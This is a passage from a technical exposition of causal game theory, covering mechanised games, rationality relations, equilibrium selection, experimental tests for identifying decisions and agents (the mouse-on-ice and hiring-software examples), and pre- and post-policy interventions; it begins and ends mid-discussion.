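Each driver yields in 600 rounds in every case except the traffic light, so an analyst can distinguish the other cases only from records of both drivers. An analyst who assumed the drivers decided independently when they had a mediator would expect 100 crashes and find none.

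A model that assumes a public signal would also fail to fit the same records. With a public signal, both drivers yield only when they are playing the symmetric equilibrium, which produces on average one crash for every four rounds in which both yield. It would therefore be very unlikely to produce 300 rounds in which both yield without also producing a crash.

The programs' recorded choices violate Aumann's inequalities, because whenever one program yields, so does the other, and daring would have earned it 7 instead of 6. No system of signals could make rational drivers with these payoffs behave this way, so the analyst should suspect dependent noise or a mistake about the payoffs.

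Frequencies that satisfy the inequalities are less informative, because dependent noise can also produce them. An experiment could help show whether the drivers are using private messages. If they are, changing driver 1's message should change what driver 1 does but not what driver 2 does, and stopping the messages should end the coordination.

An analyst might also mistake shared randomness for a causal effect. In the mediator's records, driver 2 yields every time driver 1 dares. An arrow from driver 1's decision to driver 2's would fit the records perfectly, but it would wrongly imply that forcing driver 1 to dare is safe. Driver 2 would still follow the mediator and yield only two thirds of the time, so a third of the forced rounds would end in a crash.

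Agents' actions can be correlated even if the agents share no randomness within a round. If driver 1 always yields in one town and driver 2 always yields in another, the pooled records look just like those from the traffic light, though nobody in either town is randomising. The analyst has to separate the two towns' records before testing for independence.

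## Writing down how agents choose their policies

In a game diagram, the arrows into a decision come from the variables that the agent sees when acting. By then, the agent has already chosen a policy based on the payoffs, the probabilities and the other agents' policies, but the diagram has no arrows for these influences on the policy.

If the share of hard workers in the job-market game falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and nothing else changes, none of the old equilibria still holds, because a firm that learns nothing from education now prefers to reject everyone. In one new equilibrium, all the hard workers and two thirds of the lazy ones go to university, and the firm hires two in five graduates and no non-graduates. In the other new equilibria, nobody goes to university and the firm hires no one.

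The arrow from temperament to the worker's decision means only that workers know their own temperament, so it doesn't explain this change. The lazy workers who now study are as lazy as before, and they study because the firm no longer hires non-graduates.

### Mechanism variables and rationality relations

Hammond and colleagues add the missing dependences in three steps, and call the result a mechanised game.

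The first step gives every variable a new parent, called a mechanism variable, whose value is the whole probability table or decision rule that governs the original variable. The job-market game needs five. One is the probability $p$ that a worker is hard-working, and two are the payoff tables. The worker's decision rule consists of the probabilities $s$ and $t$ that a hard and a lazy worker go to university, and the firm's consists of the probabilities $a$ and $b$ that it hires a graduate and a non-graduate. (Dawid had drawn similar variables in 2002, but without any arrows between them.)

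The second step adds arrows from mechanism variables to decision rules. Each of the two rules could depend on any of the other four mechanism variables, so there are at most eight arrows. None points to a payoff table or to $p$, because the situation fixes those values. Hammond and colleagues assume that every agent knows these values.

The third step gives each decision a rationality relation, which lists the decision rules that the agent might adopt for each combination of values of the other mechanism variables. The list must always contain at least one rule. If agent $i$ plays best responses, the relation for its decision $D$ is

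$$\pi_D\in r_D(\pi_{-D},\theta)\iff \pi_D\in\arg\max_{\hat\pi_D}\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}^i}\mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi_D,\,\pi_{-D})}[U],$$

where $\pi_{-D}$ stands for all the other decision rules and $\theta$ for the probabilities and payoffs. With the payoffs of the job-market game, and $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, the two relations come down to four comparisons.

| Probability | Equals 1 if | Equals 0 if |
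|---|---|---|
| Hard worker studies, $s$ | $a-b>1/5$ | $a-b<1/5$ |
| Lazy worker studies, $t$ | $a-b>2/5$ | $a-b<2/5$ |
| Firm hires a graduate, $a$ | $2ps>(1-p)t$ | $2ps<(1-p)t$ |
| Firm hires a non-graduate, $b$ | $2p(1-s)>(1-p)(1-t)$ | $2p(1-s)<(1-p)(1-t)$ |

If the two sides of a comparison are equal, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1. A policy profile that satisfies every relation is a rational outcome of the game, and here the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

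These ties are why the models use relations instead of functions, which would give only one rule in each case. If the modeller made the firm hire whenever it was indifferent, the equilibrium in which half the hard workers study would disappear, because that equilibrium requires $b=4/5$.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) still uses functions. It keeps the rationality relation as a test, which an agent passes if its function always selects a rule that the relation allows. This makes each agent's behaviour definite, but the results depend on how the modeller breaks ties. In the job-market game with $p=1/2$, the firm's function gives one response to "nobody studies" and one to "everybody studies", so each of those families of equilibria shrinks to at most one member. Some functions leave a game with no solution. For example, suppose a goalkeeper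 wants to dive to the side where the footballer shoots, the footballer wants to shoot to the other side, and both choose left when indifferent. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose each side with probability 1/2, but these two players never randomise, so no pair of decision rules satisfies both functions.

### Agents with several decisions

Under the best-response relation, an agent changes one decision rule at a time. If every agent has only one decision, the rational outcomes are Nash equilibria. But an agent with two decisions may gain by changing both rules even when it can't gain by changing either alone, so a rational outcome may not be a Nash equilibrium.

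For example, someone books a flight to Rome or Oslo and then a hotel in one of those cities. The trip is worth 2 if both bookings are for Rome, 1 if both are for Oslo and 0 otherwise. One policy is to fly to Oslo and book a hotel in Oslo whichever flight they booked. Changing only the flight or only the hotel reduces the value to 0, so this policy satisfies the relation at both decisions. It is not a best response, because changing both bookings to Rome raises the value to 2.

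A stricter relation would also require the hotel booking to be the best one after a flight to Rome, even though the traveller never takes that flight. This requirement rules out the policy. Relations of this kind give subgame-perfect equilibria. They still allow Bob and Alice to both toss fair coins, because Bob has no unused observations for them to apply to.

### Agents who do not optimise

A rationality relation can describe any way of choosing a policy. For an agent who is content with a good enough result, Hammond and colleagues allow every rule whose expected utility is within some $\varepsilon$ of the highest available. Weaker assumptions about rationality, like this one, enlarge the set of possible outcomes. In the job-market example, again with $p=1/2$ but with $\varepsilon=0.1$ for the firm, the firm's expected payoff is $b-1/2$ if nobody studies, so it may adopt any $b$ of at least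 0.9. The workers still do not study, but their expected payoff can be anything from 4.5 to 5, instead of exactly 5.

For an agent who always acts at random, the relation contains only one rule, which gives every action the same probability. This rule does not depend on the payoffs or the other agents' policies, so it needs no arrows from other mechanism variables.

### Finding the arrows that matter

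A mechanism variable is relevant to a decision rule if changing that variable alone can change which rules the relation allows. Koller and Milch defined strategic relevance between decision rules, and Hammond and colleagues extended the idea to probabilities and payoffs. Both versions can be tested using the graph, without payoff numbers.

The test depends on which paths in the diagram are open, meaning that no variable along them blocks them. A variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head blocks it unless the value of that variable, or of something it affects, is known. Any other variable in the middle of a path blocks it if its value is known. In the diagram for testing a decision, each mechanism variable has a single arrow, to its own variable. The decision and everything the agent sees when making it count as known. A mechanism variable is strategically relevant if an open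 path connects it to one of the agent's own utilities that the decision can affect.

| Mechanism variable | Relevant to the worker's rule | Relevant to the firm's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being hard-working | No | Yes |
| Worker's decision rule | | Yes |
| Firm's decision rule | Yes | |
| Worker's payoffs | Yes | No |
| Firm's payoffs | No | Yes |

The path from the worker's rule to the firm's payoff runs through the worker's education and temperament. It is open at education because the rule and temperament both have arrows to education, which the firm knows. It is also open at temperament because the firm does not know the worker's temperament. So what the firm can infer about temperament from a degree depends on who chooses to study.

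The worker does not need to know the firm's payoffs, because the firm's decision rule already determines the chance of a job. The firm's payoffs still affect the worker indirectly. If hiring lazy workers became more costly, the firm might change its rule, and the worker would respond to the new rule.

Workers who know their own temperament do not need to know the probability of being hard-working to decide whether to study. But if there were no lazy workers, any rule for lazy workers would be a best response, so this probability can affect the full set of best responses. For the ordinary best-response relation, Hammond and colleagues therefore add a second condition, also counting mechanism variables that affect what the agent sees. Six of the eight arrows remain under the best-response relation, and five under strategic relevance.

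Fox and colleagues explain that the test for strategic relevance never misses a relevant variable, but an arrow it keeps is guaranteed to matter only for some choice of payoffs and probabilities. If the firm gained 1, rather than lost 2, by hiring a lazy worker, it could hire everyone. It would not need to know the worker's rule, though the arrow would still be in the graph.

The worker's rule and the firm's rule are relevant to each other, so their arrows form a cycle, and neither agent can choose a rule first. The cycle exists because the firm cannot see temperament. If it could, it would hire hard workers and reject lazy ones whatever rule the worker followed. The worker could then take the firm's rule as given, and nobody would study. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) notes that equilibria are easier to compute when the relevance graph has no cycles.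 Analysts can also use relevance to find subgames, the parts of a game that they can solve separately.

### Mechanisms that depend on one another

Causal modellers usually assume that the mechanisms in a system are independent, so that changing one does not change the others. In the lawn example, rewiring the sprinkler does not change how the grass responds to water. In a game, some mechanisms depend on others, and the arrows between mechanism variables represent this dependence. When the share of hard workers fell to 1/4, the worker's and the firm's rules also changed.

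In the mechanised game, only $p$ changes. The payoffs and the rationality relations stay the same, and the new decision rules follow from them. An analyst who compared records from before and after the fall would find new probabilities for temperament, education and hiring, and might mistake this one change for three separate ones. Because the decision rules respond to $p$, the independence assumption can still hold for probabilities and payoffs, but not for decision rules. An analyst who intervenes on a mechanism variable therefore has to work out how the agents would adapt.

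Jørgensen and colleagues point out that utility variables raise a different problem with independence. Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. If the graph has a separate utility variable for each agent, the two variables are logically related, since one cannot change while the other stays the same. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore leave utilities out of the graph and treat them as functions of its variables.

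### When there are several equilibria

Each rational outcome gives its own probability distribution over the game's variables, so a mechanised game generally gives a set of distributions. This is the main limit on what the model can predict. Better measurements of the payoffs would not narrow the set, because the calculation already assumes the payoffs are exactly right.

The sets of equilibria can be very large. *General Social Agents* (2025) reports calculations for 1,500 two-player games, one of which has 10,051 symmetric equilibria. The paper uses a procedure by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten to select one equilibrium per game, and obtains a prediction for 1,487 games. Only 467 of those had a single symmetric equilibrium before selection.

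*Attaining Human's Desirable Outcomes in Human-AI Interaction via Structural Causal Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) has a household example small enough for comparing the ways of dealing with this. A robot can either cook, which is worth 1 to it, or help take out the rubbish. A person can either call in outside help with the rubbish, which is worth 1 to the person, or take it out with the robot. If they take it out together, each gets 2. If only one of them tries, that one gets 0. Liu and colleagues list two equilibria, one in which the robot and the person collaborate and one in which the robot cooks and the person calls for help. There is also a third, in which each chooses by tossing a fair coin.

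| Approach | Probability that they collaborate | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Between 0 and 1 | None |
| Prior with equal weights | 5/12 | How likely each equilibrium is |
| Quantal response with $\lambda=1$ | 1/4 | How often agents make mistakes |
| Highest total payoff | 1 | Which equilibrium agents select |

An analyst can bound an answer by reporting its lowest and highest values over all the equilibria, or check whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. This assumes only that the agents satisfy the rationality relations. The bounds give no information about collaboration in the household, but in the job-market game both bounds on the firm's expected payoff are 1/2.

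**A prior on policies.** With a probability for each rational outcome, the analyst can average over them. Liu and colleagues write the probability of an outcome $y$ as

$$P(y)=\int_{\pi\in\mathcal{R}}P(y\mid\pi)\,P(\pi)\,d\pi,$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rational outcomes. The game does not supply $P(\pi)$, and in the household the answer depends almost entirely on it. One possible source is *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which scores equilibria by how much they stand out to the players and suggests reading the scores as probabilities.

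A prior is more useful when there is evidence to update it. Recall the labour economist who gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the equilibria in which no workers, half the hard workers and all workers study. After meeting one graduate, the economist should give the equilibria in which everybody studies a probability of

$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.3\times\frac14+0.2\times1}=\frac{8}{11}.$$

The graduate's expected payoff is then $\frac{3}{11}\times4+\frac{8}{11}\times\frac72\approx3.64$, a single number in place of the set {7/2, 4}.

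Liu and colleagues mainly want to bring about the good equilibrium, so they fix the robot's policy before the person chooses. If the person knows that the robot will help with the rubbish, their only best response is to collaborate.

**Quantal response.** This approach assumes that agents make mistakes, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual logit form, agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ with probability

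$$\pi_i(a_i)\propto\exp\left(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})]\right),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. When $\lambda=0$ the agent acts at random, and as $\lambda$ grows its behaviour approaches a best response. Every action has a positive probability, so agents meet every situation that chance and their own actions can produce, and each has exactly one response to the others' policies. The rationality relation has become a function.

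Several equilibria can remain, though. If the person collaborates with probability $x$, the robot's expected gain from helping instead of cooking is $2x-1$, and the person's calculation is the same. In equilibrium both collaborate with the same probability, which satisfies

$$x=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(2x-1)}}.$$

For $\lambda$ up to 2, the only solution is $x=1/2$. At $\lambda=3$ there are three, at about 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. Quantal response therefore gives a single prediction here only if the agents are quite careless, and the modeller still needs evidence about $\lambda$.

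*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) makes the rule for choosing among equilibria part of the game's definition. The modeller specifies this rule and an equilibrium concept along with the players, actions, payoffs and information. The equilibrium conditions then serve as the equations of a structural causal model with cycles.

In their models, cycles can run between the actions themselves. For example, two agents may each adjust their output to the other's:

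$$q_1=\theta_1-\tfrac12q_2+\varepsilon_1,\qquad q_2=\theta_2-\tfrac12q_1+\varepsilon_2.$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are known conditions, and $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent shocks with equal variance. Solving the equations gives $q_1=\frac43(\theta_1+\varepsilon_1)-\frac23(\theta_2+\varepsilon_2)$, so each shock affects both outputs. Given the known conditions, the outputs have a correlation of −0.8, whereas a graph with only the arrows from each $\theta$ to its own $q$ would imply that they are independent.

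These equations have only one solution, so the selection rule doesn't affect the result. When there are several solutions, it can matter a great deal. One rule that Dadgostari and Nazemi mention picks the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability most evenly over the outcomes. In the game of chicken from the previous section, the drivers crash about 15% of the time under this rule and each has an expected payoff of about 4.2, although a mediator could give them 5.25. The prediction is unique, but it is hard to see why drivers would behave that way.

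Declaring the rule makes the assumption visible but provides no evidence for it. Dadgostari and Nazemi state their results for games in which interventions do not change the selection rule, and their theorem on identifying the effects of interventions excludes cases that require selecting among several equilibria. In a companion paper, *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins* (2026), they also require the rule to depend only on the exogenous variables and the set of solutions, so history has no separate role. Suppose two towns have the same payoffs and the same share of hard workers, but by custom everybody studies in one and nobody studies in the other. The rule can assign them different equilibria only if the modeller includes the custom among the exogenous variables.

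## Testing which variables are decisions

A modeller usually uses judgement to choose which variables to draw as decisions. In the job-market game, this is easy when a person at the firm does the hiring, but harder when software does. The software turns applications into offers with fixed probabilities, as a chance variable would, but somebody built it to make the firm money.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment to test whether a variable is a decision. It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, and infers that an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. So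 a variable is a decision if the rule governing it would change if its effects on some outcome changed.

The previous section took the decisions as given and worked out which mechanism variables their rules depend on. Kenton and colleagues instead find the arrows between mechanism variables by experiment, then use those arrows to identify the decisions.

### A mouse on ice

In the simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right ($D$). The floor is icy, so its new position ($X$) matches its choice with probability $p=0.75$, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and on the left otherwise. The mouse's payoff ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule $\tilde D$, the slipperiness of the ice $\tilde X$ (which sets $p$) and the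 placement of the cheese $\tilde U$ (which sets $q$).

Going right finds the cheese with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, which exceeds the probability for going left by $(2p-1)(2q-1)$.

| What the mouse has learned | Cheese if it goes right | Cheese if it goes left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.75$, $q=0.9$ | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| The cheese is usually on the left ($q=0.1$) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
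| The ice usually reverses its choice ($p=0.25$) | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |

The mouse's rule responds to both the cheese and the ice, so both have arrows to $\tilde D$. But the mouse cares about the ice only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. To separate goals from means, Kenton and colleagues cut connections. An experimenter cuts a variable $V$ off from its parents by setting its mechanism to some $\tilde v$ that makes $V$ ignore them:

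$$\Pr(V\mid Pa_V, do(\tilde V=\tilde v))=\Pr(V\mid do(\tilde V=\tilde v)).$$

They call an arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

- $\tilde V$ can still respond to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has cut $W$'s children off from $W$.
- $\tilde V$ no longer responds to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has cut $V$'s children off from $V$.

A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables.

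If the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position $X$, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so the arrow from $\tilde X$ is not terminal. The payoff $U$ has no children to cut off, so the mouse still responds to changes in the cheese's location. If the mouse's choice $D$ no longer affects its position, the mouse has no reason to respond to the cheese either. The arrow from $\tilde U$ is therefore terminal, which makes $D$ a decision, $U$ a utility and $X$ a chance variable.

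The condition about $V$'s own children excludes variables that adapt for some other reason. For example, engineers may refit a formula for predicting clicks whenever users' habits change. They would do so even if the prediction affected nothing else in the model, so the prediction is not a decision.

The mouse also has to know about each change, so Kenton and colleagues imagine placing it in the squares repeatedly, keeping each change in place until the mouse's behaviour settles.

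### Recovering the game graph

The full procedure tests every pair of variables, including mechanism variables. For each pair, the experimenter holds all other variables fixed, varies one member and checks whether the other responds. The experimenter then tests which mechanism arrows are terminal, labels the decisions and utilities, and assigns those linked by terminal arrows to the same agent. The experimenter sets every other rule while testing one, so it doesn't matter which of several equilibria the agents would otherwise be in.

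Kenton and colleagues prove that if the real system is a game, the procedure recovers its graph exactly, under five assumptions:

- Every agent has at least one decision and one utility, causal paths from decisions to utilities connect all of them, and no two agents share a utility.
- Agents play a subgame-perfect equilibrium after any change to the mechanisms.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch rules without a reason.
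- Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows entering them.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

In the proof for a decision $D$ with two actions, 0 and 1, the experimenter first gives the agent a payoff of 1 for $D=1$ and 0 for $D=0$, so the agent chooses 1. When the experimenter swaps the payoffs, the agent chooses 0, so its rule responds to the payoffs. Once the experimenter cuts $D$ off from its effects, all rules are equally good. The agent breaks ties in a fixed order, so its rule then stays the same when the payoffs are swapped.

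The assumption about terminal arrows excludes false positives by stipulation. The theorem therefore shows that experiments can recover the graph of a system that is already a game, not that everything that adapts is an agent. Under weaker conditions, which Kenton and colleagues also list, the procedure still finds the decisions but may label other variables as decisions too.

The procedure can misidentify agents and decisions when the assumption about utilities fails. If a person and a robot share a payoff, the procedure treats them as a single agent. If each of two agents affects only the other's payoff, and one of them sees what the other did, the procedure can mistake a decision for a chance variable. This is because an agent might choose a rule for how the other will respond to it, but the test holds the other's rule fixed.

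### The firm's hiring software

Suppose nobody goes to university and half the workers are hard-working. If the firm loses $L$ by hiring a lazy worker, its expected payoff is $(3-L)/2$ from hiring and $-1/2$ from rejecting, so it should hire when $L$ is below 4. In the original game, $L$ is 2.

If the firm retrains its software whenever its payoffs change, raising $L$ to 5 makes the software reject everyone. If the firm and the workers received fixed sums whatever the software did, changing these sums would give the firm no reason to change the software's rule. The arrow from the firm's payoffs to this rule is therefore terminal, and hiring is a decision.

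If the firm installed the software once and never retrains it, the software keeps hiring whatever the value of $L$. No mechanism variable affects its hiring rule, so hiring is a chance variable. The firm's payoff is then not a utility variable either, because no rule in the model responds to it.

Whether a variable is labelled a decision affects predictions. Suppose the software hires every non-graduate, nobody studies, and the share of hard workers falls to 1/4. If the software stays fixed, everyone still gets a job and the firm loses 0.75 per applicant on average. If the firm retrains the software and the players reach one of the new equilibria from the previous section, at most 30% of workers get jobs.

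Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about a thermostat. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep working as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they say that a program trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once its policy is frozen, but the whole training process is.

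The right label therefore depends on the time scale. If the firm retrains its software every January, hiring is a chance variable in a forecast for next month and a decision in a forecast for the next ten years. (Natural inclinations, whose mechanisms stay the same however often agents override them, are chance variables on this test.)

### Groups that act as one agent

The job-market game treats a firm as one agent, although a firm is a group of people. Jørgensen and colleagues ask when this is legitimate. Their agents always select a rule that the rationality relation allows, but any behaviour can meet this condition, because anything maximises a constant utility function. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given what it observes, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

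To treat a group as one agent, the modeller needs a simpler model in which a single variable replaces the group's. One map, $\tau$, translates values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones. Another, $\omega$, translates interventions on mechanisms. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention $y$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{detailed}}(\tau(V)\mid do(y))=\Pr\nolimits_{\text{simple}}(V^*\mid do(\omega(y))).$$

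If there are several equilibria, the two models must give the same set of distributions. The group is a collective agent if the variable that replaces it is an agent in the simple model.

Their main example comes from reinforcement learning. An "actor" chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and, through it, a reward. A "critic" reports the reward it expects from each action. The actor's goal is to choose the action with the highest reported value, and the critic's goal is to report accurately. The test of Kenton and colleagues identifies two agents, neither of which has the reward as its utility. But if the critic is accurate, the actor picks the action with the highest expected reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the system could also be accurately described as one agent maximising reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is a valid abstraction.

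They also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if no member's rule ever responds to other mechanisms. This holds provided that every intervention in the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed model and that the simple model keeps all the information the group observes. For example, a set of hiring programs that nobody ever retrains cannot become a non-trivial agent by working together.

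Agents with the same goal need not form a collective agent. Suppose two friends share the payoffs of the traveller in the previous section, and one books the flight while the other books the hotel, each without seeing the other's choice. A single agent would always choose Rome, but the friends could both choose Oslo, since neither gains by switching alone. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with the same payoffs to show that two agents who play best responses may not be equivalent to one. If each friend instead assumed that the other would adapt to their choice, both would choose Rome, and they would be a collective agent. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would assign both bookings to one agent in either case. They regard this as a mistake to be fixed in later work.

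Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and trained a neural network to translate each change into a change in the preferences of five imaginary national agents. The table compares the resulting predictions with a baseline that leaves out the changes.

| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
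|---|---|---|
| Maximise citizens' total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Randomly chosen dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The result for total utility is mainly a check on the method, because adding up the citizens' utility functions gives a national utility function of exactly the form the model assumes. The result for median voting is more informative, since nothing guaranteed that such countries would behave like agents. The dictator result is harder to interpret, because each country behaves exactly like an agent with its dictator's preferences once chance has picked the dictators, but the model still fails because those preferences vary from draw to draw.

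### What the answer depends on

The test's result depends on which changes the experimenter can make. Raising the firm's loss on lazy workers from 2 to 3 would not change the software's hiring rule even after retraining, so an experimenter who tried only that change would classify hiring as a chance variable.

The test's result also depends on which variables are in the model. If the modeller leaves out the firm's payoff, the experimenter can't cut the link between hiring and the payoff. The hiring rule then keeps responding to the share of hard workers whatever other links the experimenter cuts, and the test misses the decision. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is the utility. If only the blueprint is left out, the thermometer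 becomes the decision. If only accuracy is left out, the blueprint is still a decision, but the thermometer becomes the utility.

Kenton's *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* accepts this dependence, describing its method as working "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any verdict about agency rests on arbitrary choices of this kind, including what counts as adapting. Software that hires only graduates, for example, responds to each application but always follows the same rule, so whether it adapts depends on which changes count. Someone building a causal game, though, has a reason to count changes in the rule, because they need to know whether to work out a new rule when something else changes.

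In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarises the paper, Ryan Carey objected that the test requires someone to have already separated mechanisms from ordinary variables. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objective answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that repeated games provide a natural division. If a program repeatedly chooses between slot machines, its rule in one round depends on earlier payouts, and therefore on the machines' payout probabilities. If the graph leaves out the earlier rounds, this dependence becomes an arrow between mechanisms. Everitt said that the spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. To use this approach, the modeller must first decide whether a round is a moment or a generation.

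MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original test, make a related objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent only in the version that has them. They instead propose a graded measure that compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well random guessing does. A mouse that sees the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always does so scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

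This measure is easier to compute, but it tests for something different. In the original game with nobody studying, fixed software that hires every applicant also scores 0.69, because hiring is the best choice. The score does not show that the software would still hire everyone if $L$ rose to 5. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not generalise to new conditions.

The experiments are rarely practical. To test the firm's rule, someone would have to make every worker follow a prescribed rule, change the firm's payoffs and wait for hiring to settle, then repeat this for other rules and payoffs. In reply to a question, zac_kenton estimated that the computation needed grows with the square of the number of variables. That counts only the pairs to be tested, but the published procedure also goes through every combination of values of the remaining variables, and the number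 of combinations grows exponentially. He suggested merging variables when the procedure needs too much computation. He expected this to preserve whether a system contains any agents, though not how many.

Everitt considers the availability of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant", because he values the work mainly for clarifying concepts. Kenton and colleagues also suggest treating the experiments as thought experiments, or running them in software simulations, where they take few resources. Hiring software is easier to test than a human manager, because the firm could retrain a copy with different payoffs and compare its rule with the original's. For a human manager, the firm would have to rely on how the manager responded to past changes in payoffs, and the workers' behaviour may have changed at the same time.

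## Asking what an intervention would do and what would have happened

A firm that retrains its hiring software will change its hiring rule when the share of hard workers falls, but only if it knows about the fall. The effect of a change in a game therefore depends on who knows about it in time to respond. A pre-policy intervention is a change that agents know about before they choose their policies, so they can adapt. A post-policy intervention comes after they have chosen, so their policies stay the same.

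Hammond and colleagues compute pre-policy and post-policy interventions in opposite orders. For a pre-policy intervention, the analyst changes the game and then finds the equilibria of the new game. For a post-policy intervention, the analyst finds the equilibria of the original game and then makes the change with the policies held fixed. The distinction depends on whether the agents know about the intervention when they choose their policies, not on the order of their moves. The firm always decides about a job after the worker has decided about university, but if a ministry secretly sends workers to university, the firm cannot revise its rule.

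### Where to cut the graph

A mechanised game can represent both kinds of intervention. Suppose the ministry sends a worker to university without telling the firm. The analyst sets the education variable to "university" and removes the arrows into it, which come from temperament and the worker's decision rule. The firm still sees a graduate, but its decision rule does not change, because only mechanism variables have arrows into decision rules.

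Now suppose the ministry announces that everyone will go. The analyst sets the worker's decision rule to "always go" and removes the arrows into that rule, because the worker no longer chooses it. The arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's rule stays, so the firm adopts a best response to the new rule. An announced subsidy would also be a pre-policy intervention, but it would change the worker's payoff table, and both agents would then adapt.

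Changing a variable's distribution directly and changing its mechanism variable seem to have different effects in some cases with only one agent, although Hammond and colleagues remark that the two are essentially equivalent there. The mouse on the ice in the previous section, for example, had no opponent. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that knows this goes left and finds the cheese with probability 0.7, while a mouse that doesn't know goes right and finds it with probability 0.3.

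### Sending workers to university

As before, let $a$ be the probability that the firm hires a graduate and $b$ the probability that it hires a non-graduate. If the ministry secretly sends everyone to university, a hard worker expects $5a-1$ and a lazy one $5a-2$. Half the workers are of each type, so the expected payoff is

$$\tfrac12(5a-1)+\tfrac12(5a-2)=5a-\tfrac32.$$

In the equilibria where nobody studies, the firm never expects to meet a graduate, so $a$ can be anything from 0 to 1 and the payoff can be anything from −3/2 to 7/2. In all the other equilibria, the firm hires every graduate and the payoff is 7/2, so the answer is the interval from −3/2 to 7/2.

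Hammond and colleagues give only the two endpoints, {−3/2, 7/2}. By their definition, the answer contains the value for every equilibrium, and each value between the endpoints also comes from some equilibrium. For example, the payoff is 1 if the firm would hire half of all graduates.

The answer for an observer who sees a worker go to university was {7/2, 4}, because that observation rules out the equilibria in which nobody goes. Forcing a worker to go doesn't rule out those equilibria, and they are the ones in which the worker may do badly.

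Although the interval is wide, in every equilibrium a worker whom the ministry secretly sends to university does no better on average than one left alone. The worker's expected payoff falls from 5 to at most 7/2 if nobody would otherwise have studied, falls from 4 to 7/2 if half the hard workers would have, and stays at 7/2 if everybody would have.

If the ministry announces the measure, the firm expects to meet only graduates, half of them hard-working. It gains 1/2 on average by hiring them and loses 1/2 by rejecting them, so it hires them all. The worker's expected payoff is then exactly 7/2. When there were no graduates, the firm's rule for them could be anything, but now it has to be a best response.

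The ministry could also assign places by a fair lottery. If it announces the lottery, the firm knows that a degree reveals nothing about temperament. Graduates and non-graduates are equally likely to be hard-working, so the firm hires everyone. University costs the average worker 3/2, and half the workers go, so the expected payoff is

$$5-\tfrac12\times\tfrac32=\tfrac{17}4.$$

With a secret lottery, the payoff is $\frac52a+\frac52b-\frac34$, where $a$ and $b$ come from the original equilibria. It is lowest, at 7/4, if nobody would have studied and the firm would reject any graduate. It is highest, at 17/4, if nobody would have studied and the firm would hire any graduate.

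The last row of the table is for a fall in the share of hard workers from 1/2 to 1/4.

| Change | Worker's payoff if the firm does not know | If the firm knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes to university | −3/2 to 7/2 | 7/2 |
| A fair lottery assigns places | 7/4 to 17/4 | 17/4 |
| Fewer workers are hard-working | 13/4, 4 or 5 | 0 or 1/4 |

The first two changes make graduates more ordinary, and a firm that knows this has no reason to reject them. The third makes hiring unprofitable on average for a firm that can't tell workers apart, so the worker is much better off if the firm doesn't know about the change.

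Observing a policy is also different from imposing it. No equilibrium has workers going to university by fair lottery, so conditioning on having observed that policy gives no answer, because no equilibrium fits the evidence. Imposing the same policy gives an answer of 17/4.

### What a non-graduate would have got

Hammond and colleagues extend Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals to games as follows.

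1. *Abduction.* For each equilibrium that could have produced the evidence, update the probabilities of the exogenous variables.
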